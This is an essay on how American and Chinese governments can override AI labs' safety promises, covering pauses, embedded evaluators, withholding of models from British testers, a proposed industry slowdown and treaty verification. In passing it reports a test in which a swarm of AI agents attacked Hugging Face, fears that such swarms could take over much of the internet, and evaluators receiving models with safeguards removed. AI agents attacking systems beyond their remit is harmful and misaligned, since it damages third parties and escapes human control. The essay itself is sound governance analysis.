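American officials have the least power over a pause in training, because export controls and priority orders work best on models that already exist. To keep training going, officials would have to make engineers do work their employer had stopped. Beijing can influence training through chip imports, which is a cruder tool. DeepSeek released a model late after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei chips, but the delay was unrelated to safety.

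The promise to pause is also the one that competition undermines most. For a lab four months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up more than a third of the lead, even if nobody in government objected. The state could change this by making every lab wait, which is roughly what Anthropic calls for in its new policy.

Promises to publish and to admit outside testers are easier to undermine unnoticed than limits on military use. Dropping such a limit may require changing a contract that reporters and rivals are watching, but a lab can leave pages out of a safety report and say, perhaps truthfully, that it removed them for security.

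### When pressure makes a lab more careful

Governments' power to hurt labs has also made labs somewhat more cautious. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although its own framework did not call for it. Anthropic trained a new classifier against one jailbreak while export controls kept Fable offline. The CAC will not register a chatbot until it passes tests that a careless start-up might otherwise skip.

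Outside testing has grown in a similar way. NIST announced in May 2026 that its AI testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with "reduced or removed safeguards" so that testers can see what a model is capable of. This is good safety practice, but it also means that American labs already let officials use something close to a model that won't refuse. Providing a test version under a voluntary agreement is very different from giving the government a copy it can keep, but the habit would make a later request for more access seem less strange.

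The White House went further on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves, though the text leaves room for later laws.

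It is hard to tell how much the accord changed. In an essay earlier that month, Anthropic had already promised to bring in evaluators. OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, about seven weeks after signing, so the accord may have helped. But OpenAI had also just had a series of embarrassing security failures, which gave it other reasons to invite inspectors.

In the American cases, officials consistently wanted labs to be stricter about what customers and foreigners could do with a model, and looser about what the Pentagon could do with it. Chinese officials demand strictness about political speech, but they are not known to have asked a lab to hold back a model because it might help someone build a weapon. State leverage therefore strengthens the commitments that protect the government's own interests, which sometimes coincide with everyone else's. For example, jailbreaks that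 help hackers worry both officials and the public. But a lab can expect no help from officials in keeping a restriction on surveillance, because it protects the public from them.

Labs may also need the state for protection. If RAND is right about what the strongest level of security requires, a lab cannot keep foreign spies away from its weights without help from intelligence agencies. That help would also bring the agencies closer to the weights. A lab that refused it would be more independent of its own government, but its weights would be easier for a foreign government to steal.

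### What makes a promise harder to override

A state law gives a lab a legal reason to refuse an informal government request, but not a valid federal order. California and New York already have laws on safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a similar bill in Illinois, as Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports. But such laws may not protect a lab's best-known safety commitments. Anthropic complies with them through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the more ambitious parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy can remain voluntary.

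Liability can also add legal force to safety commitments. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants Congress to leave existing injury law intact, so that following an AI statute would not excuse a careless company. However, the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies* shields a military supplier from some claims if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. A lab that removed safeguards at the Pentagon's direction might therefore lose one of its financial reasons to object.

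A safety commitment in a contract is stronger than one in a blog post because it binds the government as well as the lab. Anthropic's two restrictions held for as long as the Pentagon wanted the contract. But a contract can't stop the government from leaving, or from using a different power against the lab as it leaves.

Publishing a promise makes it harder to change, since readers can compare the old text with the new. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy, most with the changes marked, and critics noticed within days what version 3.0 had removed. Statements to investors may matter more. Anthropic reported the research threshold in a securities filing, and a company can be sued for misleading investors in one. Neither published policies nor filings would show a change made by secret order, and a Chinese lab that publicised a security demand might be disclosing a state secret.

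Outside assessors can reveal what a lab would rather keep quiet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, the company gave a METR team access close to that of its own employees. Six researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

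In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters most when a government wants something quickly, because a report published a month late may come after the decision can no longer be reversed.

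Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR could not be a real check because it is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end its access. The terms announced a month later answer part of this criticism by giving up the veto, but they do not address the point about access. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners get their authority from law, and a bank can't end their access.

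Assessors are also subject to their own government. An American court or agency could bind METR to secrecy as easily as it could bind Anthropic. The exception for customer data might hide a dispute with a government, since governments are sometimes customers. METR could still say that it disagreed with a redaction, or stop publishing, and either would alert outsiders that something had happened. This protection is weak, but no Chinese lab is known to offer as much.

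Releasing a model's weights makes a lab's promise to keep the model available nearly impossible to override. Once thousands of people have copies of a Kimi or DeepSeek model, neither the lab nor Beijing can withdraw it. But the lab also gives up every other promise about that model, including any restriction on its use, even by an army.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what a lab gains by withholding weights. If an actor finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that a release would add. With the paper's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, a release would add 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers after one year and 50% for the defenders, so withholding holds the defenders back more. But casual criminals,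 who have hardly any other route to such a model, would gain almost all of its usefulness from a release. A promise to withhold weights therefore protects most against casual criminals and least against a foreign intelligence agency, whichever government pressures the lab.

### Whether labs should be able to refuse

Some people think a lab's promise should give way when the request concerns national defence. They argue that soldiers answer to an elected president and Congress can forbid any use it dislikes, while a chief executive answers to shareholders. They also point out that weapons makers do not usually restrict which enemies the army may use their weapons against. In their view, a lab that decides which lawful operations its model may support is making defence policy without a mandate.

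Defenders of usage restrictions reply that a lab isn't deciding policy when it declines to sell something, because the Pentagon can buy from another lab, build its own model or ask Congress for a law. The "any lawful use" rule also came from a defence secretary's instruction, not from a vote. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the department can rewrite it. Usage restrictions therefore set limits where Congress has not legislated.

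The democratic argument is therefore a better reason for Congress to write rules than for a department to punish a supplier. The argument gets stronger as the number of capable labs shrinks. If only one model were good enough for a vital task, its maker's refusal would amount to a veto, and voters would have a fair complaint. In early 2026 the Pentagon could turn to three other labs, so Anthropic had no veto.

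Amodei accepts much of the principle. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators and would limit how fast labs may advance. The law would give elected officials powers over his own company that they do not clearly have now. His disagreement with the Pentagon is about what a lab may refuse before such a law exists. A Chinese lab can't rely on either side of this argument, because voters do not choose its government and no published Chinese rule lets a company refuse a lawful security request on grounds of conscience.

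## International agreements that rely on independent labs

A foreign government that relies on a lab's promise also has to consider what the lab's own government could make the lab do. How much this matters depends on the design of the agreement. Labs can promise each other, for example, to limit how fast they build stronger models. A lab can let another country's testers examine a model before release. Governments can also sign a treaty and make their own labs follow it.

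Promises between labs and access for foreign testers both depend on labs being able to refuse their governments. If officials can secretly order a lab to break its promise or shut the testers out, the other parties are relying on those officials, not the lab. A treaty, by contrast, depends on state leverage, because a government that signs one must be able to make its labs obey.

### The White House and the British testers

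Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Leading labs have let it examine theirs before release, although no law requires them to. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes Politico's report to a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

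The senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That reason has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws endangers anyone who hasn't fixed them, and a head start would let American agencies repair their systems first. The official also said the United States should go first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy must be fairly recent, since the two countries' institutes jointly tested models from both companies in late 2024.

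Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The company announced that the model was available only to some American organisations and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether the company held a model back. Neither lab is known to have protested and nobody has reported a threat, but both labs remembered the June export letter, which had cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models overnight.

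On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says American labs could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The White House and the two labs did not immediately answer Reuters's questions. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the change a big win for Britain, but he also relied on the Telegraph, so the public evidence for the reversal comes largely from one newspaper.

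British testers therefore regained access because the US government changed its position, and no published rule prevents it from making the same request for the next model. A testing agreement could at least require a lab to tell the institute when the lab's government has asked it to withhold something. The lab still might not be able to refuse, but the institute would know why it had not received the model.

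Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models are easier for foreigners to test because the two Chinese labs publish their weights. British or American officials can download and test these models without asking Beijing, as the US Commerce Department's testing centre has done. But they can do this only after a model's release, which is too late for the results to delay it. No Chinese lab is known to give a foreign government early access, and China's secrecy and data laws would be an obstacle for any lab that tried.

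### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was that, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time.

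His plan had three steps. First, each lab would host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done with METR. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rivals agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have made them, which reduces what a subscription is worth. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

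The plaintiffs do not object to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American antitrust law similarly allows competitors, in general, to lobby together for a rule that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour is not enough, and four executives praising the same essay may be only parallel behaviour. If a court did find an agreement, safety would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that antitrust law does not let competitors defend themselves by arguing that competition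 is harmful. Labs defending a slowdown would have to make much the same argument.

Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that labs did not need to wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It is fair to be suspicious of a leader who proposes that everyone slow down, but a leader also has the most to lose if labs outside the agreement keep going, so Anthropic's interest is less obvious than Karpf suggests.

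The president may already be able to grant something like an antitrust waiver. A permanent section of the Defense Production Act lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general has to find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not work, and officials monitor the talks. A slowdown arranged this way would depend on the White House, which could withdraw its sponsorship. The labs would therefore lose some of the independence that makes a promise between them valuable.

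### Whether a Chinese lab could join

Chinese labs can sign statements, as Zhipu did at Seoul in 2024, but Amodei's plan limits coordination between labs to democratic countries and leaves dealings with China to governments. In his November essay, he rejected stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants Washington to work with Beijing on safety while keeping U.S. export controls.

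An effective slowdown agreement would require labs to compare test results and check each other's training. Chinese engineers might need official permission to travel to the meetings. Chinese technology export rules might cover what they shared, and American export rules could cover what the American labs shared. China's Anti-Monopoly Law exempts some agreements that serve the public interest, but the regulator that fined Alibaba $2.8 billion would decide whether a slowdown agreement qualified.

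Chinese labs trail the best American ones, so Beijing would also have to accept their promise to stay behind. A Chinese lab could therefore join a slowdown that Beijing supported and keep its promise for as long as that support lasted. American labs would be relying on the Chinese government to keep supporting an agreement it had not signed.

### What a delay tells another government

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, examines how labs and governments can show that their restraint is genuine. It applies to AI an idea from the study of military crises, that a signal is convincing when a bluffer would be unwilling to make the sacrifice it requires. A lab can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can also spend money at once, spend it over time, or spend it now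 and hope to recover it later. One of the paper's examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out.

Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is a good test of this idea. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company wants other labs to delay too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. If investors reward restraint, an insincere lab might also announce a delay, so the announcement is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. But losing training time does set a lab back, and evaluators inside the company could confirm the loss.

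A voluntary delay by Anthropic is evidence about Anthropic, but Chinese officials deciding whether to restrain their own labs also need to know what OpenAI, Google and the US government will do. They would learn much more from a delay that Washington imposed on every American lab.

### The chance of a hidden breach

An example with invented numbers shows how refusal and publicity combine. Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab make the same promise, and each government has a 30% chance of ordering its lab to break it. The American lab refuses 40% of the time, and 80% of its breaches become known. The Chinese lab refuses 5% of the time, and 20% of its breaches become known.

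The chance of a hidden breach is the chance that the state orders one, times the chance that the lab obeys, times the chance that nobody finds out. For the American lab this is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.036. For the Chinese lab it is 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.228.

| Probability that | American lab | Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| The lab breaks its promise | 0.180 | 0.285 |
| The breach becomes known | 0.144 | 0.057 |
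| The breach stays hidden | 0.036 | 0.228 |
| It stays hidden although inspectors catch half of such breaches | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| It stays hidden although inspectors catch 90% of such breaches | 0.004 | 0.023 |

A hidden breach is more than six times as likely at the Chinese lab as at the American one, mostly because fewer of the Chinese lab's breaches become known. If the Chinese lab refused orders as often as the American lab but its breaches became known no more often than they do now, the probability would be 0.144, still four times the American lab's. If it still refused only 5% of orders but 80% of its breaches became known, the probability would be 0.057.

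Counting reported breaches would make the American lab look less reliable than the Chinese lab. The American lab would have a known breach about two and a half times as often, even though it breaks its promise less often. When no breach has been reported, there is still about a 4% chance that the American lab has broken its promise and about a 24% chance that the Chinese lab has.

Outside verification can close the gap. The Chinese lab's risk would fall to 0.036 if outsiders discovered about 87% of its breaches, which would require inspectors to catch about 84% of those that would otherwise stay hidden. A government that expected to be caught would probably also order fewer breaches, which would reduce the risk further.

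This calculation favours the American lab because it is based on the assumption that most American breaches become known, which is plausible for a contract dispute but not for a classified order that the lab is forbidden to disclose. If only 20% became known, the American lab's figure would also rise to 0.144. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the two governments may not be equally likely to order a breach.

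### How inspectors could check

Verification need not depend on a lab's honesty. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed a way to check limits on large training runs through the chips:

1. Each chip saves occasional snapshots of the model's weights while it works.
2. The lab keeps records of its training that explain where those weights came from.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and compare the snapshots with the records.
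4. Governments track sales of advanced chips, so that a lab cannot assemble a large undeclared stock.

Random checks can catch a small undeclared run on registered chips, but they miss runs on unregistered ones. If a lab used 1% of its registered chips for an undeclared run and inspectors examined 300 at random, the chance that none of those 300 was used in the run is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. But if there is a 30% chance that the lab used unregistered chips instead, the inspectors would catch only about 67% of breaches (0.7 × 0.95), short of the 84% they need in the example.

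American chip controls may make it harder to verify an agreement by monitoring chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Washington could require monitoring in exported American chips, but only Beijing could require it in Huawei's. Chip inspections would also miss a lab secretly giving an army a copy of its model weights, since that needs no new training run.

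### Whether Chinese control helps or hurts a treaty

Proposals for international institutions mostly assume that governments can control their labs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible bodies: one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards and perhaps check compliance, one to spread access to AI, and one to carry out joint safety research. The research body would need access to leading models, which labs or their governments might refuse. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a body that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, so each government would have a reason to regulate its own labs.

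China would find it easier to carry out such a scheme, because officials can already pressure every large lab and no lab is likely to sue. If Beijing decided that no company should train a model above some size, it could probably stop the large labs within days.

The same control lets Beijing order a secret breach of an agreement. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug organisation, which employed thousands of people to develop germ weapons. The convention provided for no inspections, and Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989. The case shows how well a state can hide a breach inside a body that looks civilian, though it is not evidence that China would cheat. China's travel controls would make it harder for an engineer to leave and reveal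 a breach.

The United States has the reverse problem. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Congress usually has to pass a statute before courts will enforce the treaty's terms against a company. Judges may read that statute narrowly. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover a woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. Under the same law, a company can insist on a warrant before inspectors enter, and the president can refuse an inspection that threatens national security.

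American enforcement can be quick. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law less than nine months after Congress passed it. American companies have also accepted foreign inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a private company's rocket plant in Utah for 13 years, while Americans watched a Soviet plant at Votkinsk. Washington had leverage over the company as its customer, because it was a defence contractor, but has less over a lab that earns most of its money from private business.

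A treaty between the two countries would therefore fail in different ways in each. American companies might delay it in court, where Chinese officials could follow the case. Chinese companies would probably comply at once with whatever Beijing ordered, including an order to cheat on the treaty. Inspections matter more in China, and Beijing would have more reason than Washington to resist them.

### When each side sees the other's labs as arms of the state

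Under international law, a government is generally responsible for what a company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Each government therefore benefits from claiming that the other government's labs are state-controlled and that its own are private businesses.

Each government has evidence that the other's labs are not independent of the state. Washington can point to China's intelligence law and to Party organisations inside companies. Beijing can point to the September request, after which Anthropic kept a model from one of America's closest allies, and to the American official who justified it by the labs' nationality. But Anthropic also refused the Pentagon and won in one court, which a state-run company would not have done. Chinese officials may well give less weight to that lawsuit than to the appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon.

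The drafters of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty faced a similar disagreement. The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States wanted to allow companies too. They compromised by making each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requiring it to authorise and continually supervise them. An AI treaty with such a clause would end arguments about whether a lab had acted alone, because the lab's government would be responsible for the breach either way.

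The drawback of such agreements would be closer government supervision of labs. A US agency required by treaty to keep inspectors in every lab would be better placed to enforce a slowdown. It would also know more about each lab's unreleased models if the Pentagon again wanted one without restrictions. The treaty could forbid officials to use inspection powers for other purposes, but American courts could enforce that ban more credibly than Chinese ones.

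### Where the official talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a more regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

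The United States and China published separate, slightly different texts on the summit between Trump and Xi, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised it "in November". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still refers to AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

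The channel might be for incidents like one reported near-miss in the spring of 2026. During the conflict with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, which led to a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. According to a Chinese commentary on the business site Huxiu, which summarises a CNN report based on four sources, aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter. Neither government has linked the incident to the channel.

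In November Bessent said that Washington and Beijing were building direct links so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik). A week later it was still unclear who would staff them or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). According to the Huxiu commentary, the two sides also disagreed about who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

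The warning channel between Washington and Beijing relies on state leverage in both countries, because a government can only warn of incidents it knows about. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that American labs must report security incidents involving their models, and Chinese regulators can already demand such information. Independent labs would still help, because Beijing could compare Washington's warnings with what an American lab or its outside evaluators published. Washington would have no similar check on Beijing's warnings.

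Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the meeting was warm but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

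Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He once described the promise as covering "any" military decisions, and elsewhere as covering only "major" operations. The promise resembles the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused to give up, but it binds armies, and no way of checking it has been published. The labs could not provide one either, because Anthropic cannot see what its models do on military systems.

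As of early December, neither government seems to have published an account of the November round of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have a tariff truce to settle.
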